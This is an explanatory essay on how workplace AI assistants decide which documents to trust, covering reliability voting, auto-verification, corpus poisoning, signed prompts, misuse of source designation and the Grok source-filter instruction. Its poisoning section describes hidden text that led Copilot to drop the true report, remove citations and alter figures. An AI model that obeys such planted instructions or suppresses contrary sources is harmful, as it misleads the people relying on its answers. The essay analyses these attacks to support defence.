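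In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot and that the correct information was on another page of its site. One of its representatives had already admitted that the chatbot used "misleading words". The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a page or a chatbot. It added that Air Canada hadn't explained why the page was "inherently more trustworthy", or why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

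The link to the correct page therefore didn't protect the airline. Rivers found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on its answer. He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. The bereavement policy didn't change, but the damages covered the difference between what Moffatt had paid and the reduced fare.

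Air Canada also relied on its tariff, the document containing its contract terms, but never gave the tribunal the relevant part. Rivers therefore ruled that the airline hadn't proved this defence, though the tariff may have been an authoritative document in its favour.

The airline eventually paid, but Moffatt bore the cost for about 15 months and had to bring a case to recover it. The decision concerns a customer and a public website, and Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked, so it doesn't settle what a company owes an employee who plans for 24 weeks of leave on an internal assistant's advice. An employee who is told "16 weeks" may be worse off than Moffatt in one respect, because Moffatt discovered the mistake when the airline refused the reduction, while the employee could return to work four weeks early and never find out.

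## Trust computed from agreement or use

People can check only a small part of a large document store. Software can estimate which of the remaining sources to trust, either from how often they agree with one another or from how people react to answers based on them.

### Cross-checking the sources

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, proposed a method based on agreement, called Reliability-Aware RAG. It keeps each source's documents separate so that it can put the same question to every source. A source could be a news site, one person's social media posts or, in a company, a SharePoint site. Before anyone uses the system, it estimates each source's reliability:

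1. The operators prepare questions that the documents should answer.
2. A language model answers each question once per source, using only that source's documents. A filter replaces answers that the documents don't support with "I don't know", and the system groups answers that mean the same thing.
3. The sources vote on each question. They all start with a weight of 1, so the most common answer wins the first round.
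4. The system sets each source's reliability to the share of its answers that match the winners, leaving out "I don't know".
5. It converts reliability into a new weight and repeats the vote until the weights settle or it reaches a set number of rounds.

The conversion is:

weight = number of sources × reliability − 1

Suppose one of nine sources answers 120 questions and matches the winning answer on 90 of them. Its reliability is 90/120 = 0.75, and its weight is 9 × 0.75 − 1 = 5.75.

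When a user asks a question, the system works down the list from the most reliable source and keeps the first four that have an answer. It then takes a weighted vote of their answers. In a test with 1,000 sources, this was 76.8% accurate, compared with 68.9% for using the four most reliable sources whether or not they had anything relevant. Using all 1,000 sources raised accuracy to 78.0% but meant processing over 100 times as much text.

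The researchers also tested nine sources, some correct 90% of the time and the rest 10%. The table shows accuracy on one public set of questions.

| Unreliable sources (of 9) | Ordinary RAG | Equal votes | Reliability-Aware RAG | Weights from true reliabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.2% | 74.0% | 73.7% | 74.5% |
| 4 | 45.8% | 63.4% | 69.6% | 69.9% |
| 7 | 29.4% | 32.7% | 55.8% | 55.8% |

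Cross-checking worked even though seven of the nine sources were usually wrong, because the wrong sources rarely agreed with each other. The researchers wrote nine different false answers to each question, and a source giving false information picked one at random. They also built each source independently, so the experiment didn't test copying between sources, which is common among company documents.

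The method did fairly well on real claims by two politicians and an account on X, using Google News for the cross-checks. It estimated their reliabilities at 0.18, 0.54 and 0.66, compared with 0.17, 0.61 and 0.74 from fact-checks. But many outlets cover politicians' claims, and Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that the method is hard to apply to specialised topics with few references. Much of a company's internal information is about such topics.

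### How six copies outvote a policy

A standard way to weight votes uses the logarithm of the odds that a source is right. If r is the source's reliability:

weight = ln(r ÷ (1 − r))

Adding these weights is correct if there are two possible answers, equally likely at the start, and the sources make mistakes independently. Suppose the signed leave policy has a reliability of 0.9 and six stale copies of the wiki's figure have a reliability of 0.6 each.

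| Source | Leave stated | Weight of each | Number | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed policy | 20 weeks | 2.20 | 1 | 2.20 |
| Stale copies | 16 weeks | 0.41 | 6 | 2.43 |

(The total uses the unrounded weight of 0.405.) Five copies would total 2.03 and lose. The sixth changes the result and makes 16 weeks appear 56% likely. But the copies all repeat one wiki page, so together they should get a single weight of 0.41, which makes 20 weeks 86% likely. Someone who pastes the old figure into one more slide deck can therefore change the answer without adding any evidence about leave. The arithmetic causes this problem, so it would occur even if repetition had no effect on the language model itself.

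Estimating reliability from agreement can make the problem worse. Suppose Reliability-Aware RAG treats the policy and the six copies as seven sources and asks them ten questions. The policy disagrees with the copies on four questions and is right each time. The copies win every vote, so the system gives each copy a reliability of 1.0 and a weight of 6. The policy gets a reliability of 0.6 and a weight of 3.2. In the next round, the copies win again by a weighted vote of 36 to 3.2.

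### Finding the copies

If two sources share many mistakes, one has probably copied from the other. Independent sources often agree on the true answer, because there is only one, but seldom on the same false one. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, use shared mistakes to estimate the probability of copying, then count only the part of each source's vote that is likely to be independent.

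In the leave example, suppose the software treats it as certain that the six sources copied from one another and assumes, as in the researchers' settings, that copiers copy 80% of their data. The first source counts as a full vote, the second as 0.2, the third as 0.04, and so on. Together the six count as 1.25 votes, with a total weight of 0.51, so the policy easily outweighs them.

Dong and colleagues tested their method on lists of book authors from 877 online bookstores and checked the results for 100 books against the books' covers. Simple voting was right for 71% of the books. Weighting stores by accuracy raised this to 79%, allowing for copying instead raised it to 83%, and doing both raised it to 87%. A vote among only the ten most-copied stores was right for 58%, so being copied often did not indicate quality.

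Copy detection is harder in the leave example because the method has to judge which shared answers are false, and if the copies dominate the vote, it will treat their answer as true. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) adds that looking for shared mistakes doesn't work when sources copy from a good source, and that copying can pass through several sources. The wiki page was accurate in 2023, so there was no mistake to notice when someone copied it into an onboarding guide, or when someone else copied the guide into slides.

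*Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (Berti-Equille, 2026) studied the same problem with AI models as the sources. Six of the 13 agents used the same weak model, and several standard methods that reward agreement ranked those six as the most reliable. One such method, Dawid–Skene, scored 50.0% on 160 general-knowledge questions, below the 62.4% of a simple majority vote. Counting agents that shared a model as about one vote raised accuracy to 71.6%. On 10,000 questions the gain was smaller but significant, from 67.4% to 70.7%.

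Using records of origin worked better than looking for shared errors. When Berti-Equille added agents that all gave the same wrong answer, grouping agents by their underlying model scored about 86%, while the shared-error method scored about 46% because the wrong answer had become the consensus. For company documents, the equivalent records would be version histories and links to the original file. These would identify a duplicated file but not a figure that someone had retyped.

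When the largest group was also the most accurate, discounting it usually lowered accuracy, and no statistic that Berti-Equille tried could identify these cases without known answers. With known answers to 20 questions, however, choosing the single best agent beat every voting method on three of the four benchmarks. The sources in this study were models rather than documents, but a company might similarly gain more from having the personnel office check 20 answers than from a more elaborate vote.

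Copies also make citations look stronger than they are. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* examined 256 answers from Tencent's Yuanbao search assistant that had passed a correctness check. In 33.2% of them, the supporting links led back to too few independent sources, so a reader could mistake one source for several.

The researchers then rewarded a small model for using evidence well. On 512 questions, the share of its answers that cited at least two independent sources rose from 31.4% to 61.7%, as judged by a separate model. The researchers caution that if every retrieved document has the same origin, an honest answer can't pass this test. A pass would mean that the judge made a mistake or that the model learned to present copies as independent confirmation.

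### Learning from users' reactions

Newer systems also learn from feedback. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (Lu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that raises a source's score when the source contributes to a correct answer and lowers it when the answer is wrong. The size of the change depends on how much the source's document contributed.

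The test used six sources that held the same Wikipedia documents, altered to different degrees. After 500 practice questions, the smaller of two models averaged 42.7% accuracy, against 30.6% for a system without the scores and 44.2% for one with unaltered documents. In a run with the larger model, the best source's share of use grew from about 40% to over 80%. When the sources held different documents, however, the smaller model's accuracy rose only from 28.7% to 30.6%. The system sometimes favoured a reliable source even when its documents were irrelevant.

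Lu and colleagues record every score change on a public blockchain so that no administrator can secretly favour a source, but this can't correct a score based on mistaken feedback. Their questions had known answers, whereas an employee who asks about leave usually doesn't know the right answer.

People can also give feedback only on the sources they see. In Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon's study, the weight of government sources rose from 0.90 to 0.995 after ten questions, while blogs, which never reached the top five results, stayed at 0.50. The feedback came from correct labels, so real users might have changed the weights differently.

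*Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) addresses this gap by passing feedback on to related documents, such as those from the same source or those that support each other. In the leave example, this could spread mistakes, because praise for the wiki page could raise trust in the slides that copied it.

### Guru's automatic verification

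Guru, which also has human verifiers, uses employees' behaviour to decide which documents to mark as verified. Each night, its AI agents review Guru's own pages, called Cards, and any outside documents they have used in answers. Guru's example is a rule to verify content that received five or more thumbs-ups in the past month. Other rules are based on the text, so an agent might verify a document called "2025 Benefits" during 2025, or a password guide whose advice rarely changes.

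Guru's *Setting up Knowledge Agent Quality* lists two default rules. One verifies a document after more than five thumbs-ups in a month. The other verifies a Card used in an answer if the person asking belongs to the Card's verification group and gives either a thumbs-up or no feedback. If someone in the personnel office asks about leave, gets "16 weeks" and closes the window without comment, the rule can count that as approval.

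The first rule counts thumbs-ups rather than the approval rate, so a document used in 1,000 answers can qualify if 0.6% of them get a thumbs-up, while one used in ten answers needs 60%. This favours documents that people already use a lot.

Automatic verification is on by default for agents built after January 2026, while automatic removal of the mark is off by default. The software waits seven days before reviewing a document again, so borderline documents don't change status every night. The agent's owner can edit the rules, and a log records the reason and confidence level for each decision. People can override individual decisions but can't reverse a whole night's run.

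The owner also chooses whether the agent may search all connected sources, only verified ones, or verified ones plus those with no status. Guru recommends the verified-only setting "when accuracy is critical" and suggests combining it with automatic verification.

### How verification and use reinforce each other

That combination can reinforce a mistake. Suppose the company connects its wiki and the signed leave policy to Guru, and neither has a verification status. The wiki page matches employees' wording better, so the agent relies on it and wrongly answers a question about leave with "16 weeks". Six employees find the answer clear and give it a thumbs-up, and that night the software verifies the page.

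The owner then limits the agent to verified sources, so it can no longer search the signed policy, which has no mark. The policy can't earn a mark automatically, because the software reviews an outside document only after an agent has used it in an answer. Meanwhile, the wiki page appears in more answers and gets more thumbs-ups, and its badge probably makes employees more willing to believe it.

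Several settings can break or weaken this loop:

| Setting | Effect |
|---|---|
| Search verified sources and those with no status | The agent can still find the policy and may then verify it |
| Search all connected sources | The policy stays available, but so do documents marked as unverified |
| Delete the rules based on ratings and silence | Popularity alone no longer earns a mark |
| Turn on automatic removal | Complaints can remove the wiki page's mark, if employees notice the mistake |
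| Turn off automatic verification | People must decide, so fewer documents get a mark |

For the leave question, the first setting works well if someone also marks the wiki page as unverified. The agent then stops using the page but can still find the policy. A person can also verify the policy directly. The seven-day wait slows the loop but doesn't stop it. The wait can also delay a correction. If the software verifies the wiki page the day before the company signs a new policy, it won't review the page again for a week.

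### Which documents suit computed trust

Scale is the main advantage of computed trust. Guru says that automation removes 80% or more of manual review work, again without giving a source. Software can also review documents every night, while a person might do so once a year. And a company depends less on one administrator's judgment, because a disagreement between sources can reveal that the administrator marked the wrong site. Someone still has to choose the rules and thresholds, though.

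User ratings are most informative when people can see whether the answer worked. An engineer who follows the runbook knows within minutes whether the server restarted, so five thumbs-ups from engineers are good evidence that the commands work. The same ratings for the answer "16 weeks" may show only that it was easy to read.

Accountability is also a problem. According to Guru, every Card has a designated verifier who is accountable for its accuracy, even though the software does most of the verifying, so a personnel officer could be responsible for a verified page they have never read. Counting the software as an agent in ISO's sense wouldn't change this. The log may show that the page received six thumbs-ups, but those votes aren't evidence that the company grants 16 weeks.

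When a document sets a rule, neither agreement among other documents nor popularity can establish what the rule is. Six hundred copies of the wiki page wouldn't change how much leave employees get. The policy's reliability of 0.9 makes sense only as the probability that this file contains the rule in force, and the best evidence for that is the approval record. Cross-checking can still help when most documents say 16 weeks and the policy says 20, because the software can alert the personnel office to the outdated pages.

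A company could also supply the reliability scores itself. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) can use scores that come with the retrieved documents, dividing each score by the total to get that document's weight. But if the policy scores 0.9 and six copies score 0.6 each, the copies get 80% of the total weight. The company would have to remove the copies or give them scores close to zero.

Agreement is much more useful for documents that report facts, provided the sources are independent. Suppose the duty officer reports a 40-minute outage, while the server log and an outside monitoring service both record 55 minutes. If the officer's reliability is 0.8 and the other two sources are each 0.75, the total log-odds weight is 2.20 for 55 minutes and 1.39 for 40 minutes. If the monitoring service repeats the server log, the two count as one source with a weight of 1.10, so the officer's figure has the greater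 weight.

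## Planting false content in trusted sources

Marking a site as authoritative extends trust to whatever people add to it later. Someone who wants the assistant to give a false answer can therefore add false content to a site already marked as authoritative. Researchers call this corpus poisoning, which means placing content in a document store so that the AI retrieves it and gives an answer the attacker chose.

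### How trust passes through edit rights

Suppose 40 people can edit the personnel site: 8 personnel officers, 12 payroll clerks and 20 members of a project group that finished its work in 2024. Only the head of personnel can issue leave policy. But Microsoft's "authoritative" mark covers the whole site, so a file from any of the 40 gets the same priority in Copilot as the official leave policy. In practice, everyone who can edit the site is a trusted author, and the administrator who applied the mark may never have checked who they are.

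With the weights used earlier (1.0 for the marked site and 0.7 elsewhere), the March policy scores 0.66 on the leave question. To outrank it, a false file giving 12 weeks would need a similarity above 0.94 (0.66 ÷ 0.7) on the wiki, but only above 0.66 on the personnel site. The mark therefore makes it much harder to plant a false file on the wiki, but no harder on the personnel site. An editor might not need a new file, because they could change the number in the March policy if nobody has locked it.

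In a February post, Microsoft's security researchers describe a similar problem on public websites (Microsoft, 2026). An assistant that trusts a site may also trust its unchecked comments and forum posts. A company could have the same problem if its system indexes comments on a marked news page.

More editors also mean more logins to steal. If each account had a 1% chance of being compromised in a year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n editors' accounts would be compromised is:

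1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each editor's account has a 1% chance of being stolen, the chance that at least one is stolen is 3% with three editors, 33% with 40 and 87% with 200. The 1% is invented, and real thefts aren't independent, since one fraudulent email can fool half a department. Still, removing the old project group would lower the chance from 33% to 18% with almost no effort.

### How often planted text works

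Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) showed in *PoisonedRAG* that an attacker needs to plant only a few false texts. For each question, they added five to a store of 2,681,468 genuine texts, and the model gave the false answer 97% of the time on one set of questions. The attack didn't require reading the store or querying the model. The store's size offered little protection because the model receives only the few passages that rank highest.

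The test favoured the attacker, though. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that the method works only when the system retrieves more planted texts than correct ones. If it retrieves five false passages and nothing else, the model has no correct passage to compare them with. A company is more likely to face one false file among several valid ones.

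In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) tested that situation with GPT-5-mini on 921 questions about facts in Wikipedia, planting one document per question. Some documents just stated a false answer, while others were optimised to match the question and discredit sources that gave the correct answer. The table shows how often each kind succeeded, counting only questions that the system answered correctly without a planted document.

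| System | Optimised text | Plain false statement, once retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG, with one search | 81.9% | 49.3% |
| Agent that can search repeatedly | 43.8% | 14.9% |
| Recursive system that uses code to compare about 2,600 passages | 24.4% | 16.1% |

A fourth system, in which one copy of the model argued for each document, did about as well as the agent against optimised text. But it gave no definite answer to 41.4% of questions even when nobody had planted anything.

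Korn's design can't show whether the recursive system reasons better or whether the false passage gets lost among thousands of true ones. If the second explanation is right, restricting the search to a marked site could weaken the protection by removing many of the true passages. Because it reads more, the recursive system also came across the plain false statement more often, for about 94.5% of questions compared with 61.5% for the other systems.

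The systems rarely warned the user. When given optimised text, ordinary RAG gave the correct answer and pointed out the contradiction in at most 7.5% of cases, and the agent did so in at most 14.9%. Korn's checks against human judgments suggest that the true rates are about half as high.

Optimised text is a particular problem for a company because honest documents can make similar claims. When the personnel office announced the March policy, it presumably told staff that earlier figures were out of date. An attacker can say the same in a false notice that gives the figure as 20 weeks. The wording won't show which notice is genuine, so the system needs outside evidence, such as the approval record.

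These percentages may understate the risk to a company, because a model can use its training to reject some false statements about Wikipedia topics, but its training didn't cover the company's leave entitlement. However, GPT-5-mini is a small model, and a stronger one may do better. Researchers are still studying attacks that use a single document; *ToxicRAG* (September 2026) tests one on four models and four retrieval systems.

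### Insiders, stolen accounts and outsiders

An insider may be able to plant false content with very little access. *ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of Microsoft 365 Copilot in which a fictional saleswoman writes a false sales report and shares it with an executive. She has no access to the executive's other files.

The false report alone was not enough, because Copilot presented both reports with links, which would probably have made the executive suspicious. The researchers then added text meant for Copilot rather than a human reader. Copilot left out the true report, and with further additions it dropped the citation or refused to discuss the topic. It also kept using a false report for a while after the saleswoman had deleted it, and linked to a page that no longer existed, which would make the report harder to trace.

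Copilot has changed a great deal since 2024, but the failed attempt is still relevant. It failed because the executive saw both reports. If the false report had been on a site marked as authoritative and the true one elsewhere, Copilot might have left the true report out of its answer because of the mark, even without any special text.

Someone who steals an editor's login can do whatever that editor can, and the edit history will show the editor's name. This may be easier to catch than a dishonest editor, because the login's real owner may notice and report it. A thief also has to learn the true answer and how colleagues phrase their questions, which a dishonest editor probably already knows.

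An outsider with no login needs someone or something to bring the planted document in. *DenialRAG* (2026) lists third-party imports, company wikis, and shared documentation as places where one new or altered document can steer answers. An honest employee can also bring it in, as the En Klype Salt blog's *Context Collapse, Part 3* (2026) demonstrated with Copilot for Word. In its example, an employee uses a market analysis from a compromised website as source material for a financial report. Hidden instructions in the analysis make Copilot change the report's figures and copy the instructions into the report. If a colleague later uses the report as a source, the same can happen to the colleague's document.

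The blog's author told Microsoft about the problem on 6 March 2026, and Microsoft confirmed it on 31 March. Microsoft tried two remedies, including a newer model, but the author reproduced the attack after each. The attack still worked when the post was published on 28 July. This was a demonstration rather than an incident, but it shows a weakness in relying on the list of editors, because an employee with permission to edit a marked site could save the report there.

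Outsiders have also tried to tell AI assistants directly which sources to trust. Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different prompts from 31 companies that told assistants to remember a company as a trusted source, or something similar. The companies were real businesses promoting themselves, and they hid the prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. Microsoft says the effect varied by assistant and over time, and it could no longer reproduce several earlier reports. These attempts targeted individual users' assistants, so they don't show how often anyone plants false documents in a company's document store.

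### Ordinary defences

Source weights do little against false content planted in a trusted source. In the reranking study by Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, the weights barely reduced the number of planted documents, even though every one carried a low-trust label. An attacker who can edit a site marked as authoritative doesn't need to forge a better label, because anything posted there gets one. A text outside the site could also outrank the March policy if it matched the leave question closely enough to exceed a similarity of 0.94.

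Reviewing edit permissions deals with the cause more directly. Administrators could check who can edit each marked site during the regular reviews that Microsoft recommends. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026), a Fortune article about who can view files, mentions "group access no one has reviewed in years". Edit rights can accumulate through groups in the same way. But a review can only remove people who don't need access, so it won't stop a dishonest personnel officer who needs it or an attacker who has stolen an honest officer's password.

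If changes need approval before publication, no editor can change the assistant's answer alone. This works well for rules because the approver can compare the file with the text the company adopted. An incident report has no such text to compare it with, so an approver who wasn't there during the outage may approve a false report because it looks plausible. Approvers can also miss instructions that are invisible on the page, so they should see the extracted text that the system will index. Approval also takes time, and the assistant keeps using the old policy while a new one waits.

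Anomaly detection looks for unusual text, often by measuring perplexity, which is roughly how hard a text is for a language model to predict. Zou and colleagues found that neither perplexity-based detection nor rewording text with a model was a sufficient defence. This isn't surprising, since "parental leave is 12 weeks" is as ordinary a sentence as "parental leave is 20 weeks". *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* (2026) cites work in which a single credible document with signs of authority remained effective as an attack and was harder for defences to catch. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) recommends checking at the retrieval stage, by filtering the vectors that represent documents and analysing questions and answers.

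False alarms limit the usefulness of any detector. Suppose a detector catches 90% of planted files and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate ones. In a store of 5,000 files with one planted, it would raise about 50 false alarms, and whoever checks them may soon stop looking carefully. On a site with 60 current policies, it would usually raise at most one, but a person could read every change to a site that small.

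### Signing content

Peh (2025), in *Prompt Fencing*, proposes a defence based on cryptography. The system wraps each segment of the model's input in a "fence" that states what the segment is (such as instructions or content), how far to trust it, and optionally where it came from and when. It then signs the segment:

signature = Sign(private key, hash of text and labels)

Only the holder of the private key can make a signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. A separate program checks every signature before the model receives anything, and rejects the whole input if any check fails. The model then reads the trust ratings and an instruction to ignore commands in untrusted segments.

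Peh tested this with restaurant reviews, some of which contained commands to change the rating. On Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the commands worked in 260 of 300 attempts without fences and in none of 300 with them. Making and checking the signatures took about two milliseconds per request.

The result is promising, but the signatures may not have caused most of it. Peh didn't test the same labels and instruction without signatures, and they might have worked just as well against these commands. The signatures protect against someone forging a "trusted" label, and they did so in Peh's one test of this. The experiments also didn't cover retrieved documents, or false facts such as a wrong leave figure, which contain no command for the model to ignore.

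Retrieval systems split documents into passages, and a signature on the whole March policy can't verify a single passage, because the passage has a different hash. Peh suggests keeping the fence information when the system splits a document. If the indexing program signs each passage itself, the signature shows only that the passage came through that program. The head of personnel may never have approved it. A program that automatically signs everything on a marked site as "trusted" would also sign a file planted there.

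The trust label could even make matters worse. Peh's instruction is for the model to carry out commands only from trusted segments. If the company rates its marked sites as trusted, the model might be more likely to obey a command hidden in one of their files. The model should be able to use a leave policy to find the entitlement without following any commands in it.

Rejecting the whole input creates another vulnerability, because someone who can damage one signed passage in the index could stop the assistant from answering any question that retrieves that passage.

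### Why a valid signature doesn't make a text true

A signature check uses the text, its labels, the signature and a public key. None of these shows whether the text is true, so the duty officer's mistaken outage report would pass. The check shows only that someone used the officer's key to sign it and that nobody has changed the text since.

*Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report mainly about images, audio and video, reaches the same conclusion. It says that valid provenance data "is not proof that the content is true" and that trust in the content depends on trust in the signer. It also notes that the main open standard for signed provenance covers text only in formats that can hold metadata, such as Office documents and PDFs. A RAG system that extracts plain text may therefore lose the signature.

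Signatures are more useful for rules. If the company gives the signing key only to the head of personnel, a valid signature on the leave policy is good evidence that the right office approved that text, unless someone stole the key. But replacing a policy doesn't invalidate the signature on the old one, so the system still needs a separate record of which policy is in force.

### When designation lowers the risk

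Whether designating a site as authoritative helps depends mostly on how tightly editing is controlled there compared with the rest of the store. Suppose 2,000 employees can edit the wiki, but only three of them can edit a small site that contains only current policies, where a second person must approve each change. Marking the small site as authoritative makes it much harder for the other 1,997 to change the AI's answer about leave. The three editors gain influence, but they can't publish alone, and someone can check their few changes against the approval records.

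Suppose the company marks as authoritative an intranet site that 600 people can edit without approval. A false file there would rank above valid documents elsewhere, and the "From your organization" label would give readers a reason not to check it. Without the mark, the assistant might show the signed policy beside the false file, as Copilot showed both sales reports in 2024. The company would be safer leaving the site unmarked until fewer people can edit it and someone reviews their changes.

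## Misuse by people entitled to designate

A small marked site with three editors and a second approver stops most of the company from planting a false answer. It offers much less protection against the editors, the approver, or the administrator who decides which site gets the mark. These people can mislead colleagues with the ordinary controls, without stealing a login or disguising a file, and their choice will look like any other in the settings.

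### The dispute over neutral selection

Archivists disagree about whether anyone can choose among records neutrally. Schwartz and Cook (2002), in *Archives, Records, and Power*, argue that nobody can. They say that powerful people and institutions set up archives to protect or improve their own position, and that every later step favours some accounts over others. Someone decides what to write down, someone else decides which small fraction to keep, and archivists then describe what is left and control access to it. For example, people first shaped the records of the First World War to flatter the fighting forces, and later altered them to make generals look less responsible for the slaughter on the Western Front.

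Schwartz and Cook think most of this influence comes from habits so familiar that archivists no longer see them as choices, and they don't accuse archivists of conspiracy. Nesmith (2002), in *Seeing Archives*, adds that archival work is almost invisible even to people who often use archives, because they focus on the past they are studying. An employee who reads "parental leave is 20 weeks" may likewise not know that anyone chose a source. Schwartz and Cook want archivists to admit their power so that others can question it. Cook and Schwartz's companion article of the same title (2002) asks archivists to be open about their process for the same reason.

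Greene (2013), in *A Critique of Social Justice as an Archival Imperative*, defends neutrality as a goal, arguing mainly against archivists who claimed a professional duty to pursue social justice. He accepts that archivists have power and that strict neutrality is impossible. But he thinks that if they stop aiming for it, every political faction will try to use archives for its own ends, and archivists will struggle to collect records from all sides. He wants them to be "honest brokers" who can support a cause in private and still preserve its opponents' records. He also points out that prosecutors have used murderous regimes' own files to convict their officials, evidence that would have been lost if an archivist had sabotaged the files on moral grounds.

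Boles (2019), in *To Everything There Is a Season*, also rejects a general duty to pursue justice and argues that each archive should follow its own institution's mission. This is harder to apply to a company's assistant, because the company may be a party to the dispute. Following the company's mission would not be neutral if, for example, the company and an employee disagreed about what a manager had promised.

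The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Greene doubts that objectivity is possible and wants transparency instead, which is close to what Schwartz and Cook ask for. His standard is still useful to the person applying the mark. For example, a personnel officer who thinks 20 weeks of leave is too generous should still designate the policy that grants it. Schwartz and Cook explain why somebody else should be able to check that the officer did.

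### Four forms of misuse

Suppose an operations team reports that an outage lasted 40 minutes, but the server log shows 55. Suppose also that the team's director can have sites marked as authoritative or kept out of search.

**Promoting a self-serving account.** The director has the team's own report site marked as authoritative. An employee who asks how long the outage lasted sees "40 minutes" and a working link. The answer leaves out the log's figure, and the employee can't tell that the team under scrutiny picked the source. The log is still searchable, so someone who already suspects a problem can ask for it by name. This misuse is hard to prove because the director may sincerely believe the report is better.

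The director hides a contrary account by having the site that holds the log excluded from search, using a setting meant for cleaning up permissions. The employee sees the same answer as before. But if they ask whether any other source gives a different time, the assistant now finds none, and nothing indicates that the log was removed from search. Engineers who know where the log is may still be able to open it, but they are the least likely to need the assistant's help.

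Someone with edit rights can misuse them by changing a policy and deleting the old version, so that the new terms look as if they had always applied. For example, they might change "20 weeks" to "16 weeks" in the March 2026 leave policy. The assistant then answers "16 weeks" and links to the policy, which still has its March date and shows the same figure. The old text, the date of the change and any approval are missing, so an employee who planned their leave in April may have nothing to show that the entitlement was ever 20 weeks. The company may be entitled to reduce leave in future, within the law and its contracts, but hiding the change is misuse. A digital signature would expose most such edits, but not one made by the person who holds the signing key.

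**Marking a document that reports facts as beyond dispute.** The director has someone instruct the assistant to treat the outage report as settled. If an engineer objects that the server log shows 55 minutes, the assistant gives a reply such as "The official duration is 40 minutes." The reply doesn't mention how the outage was measured, how accurate the figure is or who could correct it. Nobody has to hide the log, because the assistant gives the same answer even when the engineer quotes it.

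Calling a figure official can settle a leave entitlement, but not how long a server was down.

### Grok's instruction to ignore certain sources

In February 2025, users found an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation" in the system prompt, or standing instructions, of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. According to The Decoder (2025), it was among the chatbot's search instructions.

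xAI confirmed the change and reversed it. Its cofounder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had made it because they thought it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", as Fortune (2025) reported. Babuschkin added that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet fully absorbed xAI's culture. This is xAI's own account of the motive, so the case doesn't establish that the company meant to protect Musk. It does show that, if the account is right, one employee could change which sources everyone's answers relied on without a second person's approval.

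Grok was searching the public web, so only part of this applies to a company's assistant. But the method carries over easily, because workplace assistants also have standing instructions, and someone could add "ignore documents that give an outage longer than 40 minutes". Such a rule is unusually easy to recognise as a problem because it selects documents by what they conclude, whereas a rule to prefer server logs over staff estimates could favour either side.

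The safeguards are weaker within an enterprise. xAI let users read Grok's system prompt, and anyone could find the ignored articles with another search engine. Employees may be unable to read their assistant's instructions, and a server log may exist only inside the company.

The Grok instruction also leaked. VentureBeat reports that the user who posted the screenshots briefly got Grok to criticise Musk and Trump anyway. A chatbot's training data may cover two famous people, but a workplace model usually has no information about an internal outage except what the search returns. If an administrator removes the outage log from the search, users can't get its contents from the model, however they word their questions.

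xAI changed Grok's source instructions again that summer. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported in July that the new ones told it to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. That rule covers a whole class of sources and doesn't name anyone it protects, which makes its purpose harder to judge from the wording alone.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

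The UK Post Office scandal, which did not involve AI, shows the damage that can follow when courts trust an institution's records over the people it accuses. From 1999, the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of postmasters and employees for theft and fraud because Horizon, the accounting system used in its branches, showed shortfalls in their accounts. Courts imprisoned or fined people, or confiscated their property, according to *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, a post on the research blog Bentham's Gaze.

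In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser gave judgment in *Bates v Post Office Ltd (No 6: Horizon Issues)*, a group action against the Post Office. The case established that Horizon had errors and defects that could cause apparent discrepancies in the accounts (GRIP, *Pressure grows to rethink UK legal stance on computer evidence*). A shortfall on the screen therefore didn't prove that money was missing. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), there were reportedly more than 900 convictions based on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015. An Act of Parliament quashed them in May 2024.

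A legal presumption that computers work correctly made the convictions easier to obtain. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 excluded a computer's statement unless someone showed that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault hadn't affected the document. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that criminal courts in England and Wales now presume that the computer was working correctly. A defendant can rebut this by showing that the software may have been faulty, and the side relying on the evidence must then prove that it wasn't. To rebut the presumption, a postmaster had to find signs of a fault in the accuser's own accounting system.

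The Post Office had asked for a presumption of this kind. In a 1995 letter, it told the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, that it would have difficulty prosecuting unless courts presumed computer evidence to be accurate. The Post Office had an interest in prosecutions and was asking for a rule that favoured its own records. But the letter isn't evidence that it planned to protect a system it knew to be faulty, because Horizon came into use only in 1996.

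One worry about Section 69, according to the Law Gazette, was that prosecutions could fail just because the evidence didn't meet technical requirements. The Ministry of Justice also warns that the old wording, if restored, could now cover text messages and social media posts. The ministry would limit any reform to evidence that software generates, including AI, and leave out material that a device merely records, such as photographs and messages between people. That would presumably cover an AI assistant's answer if a prosecutor relied on it, but not an employee's own chat message.

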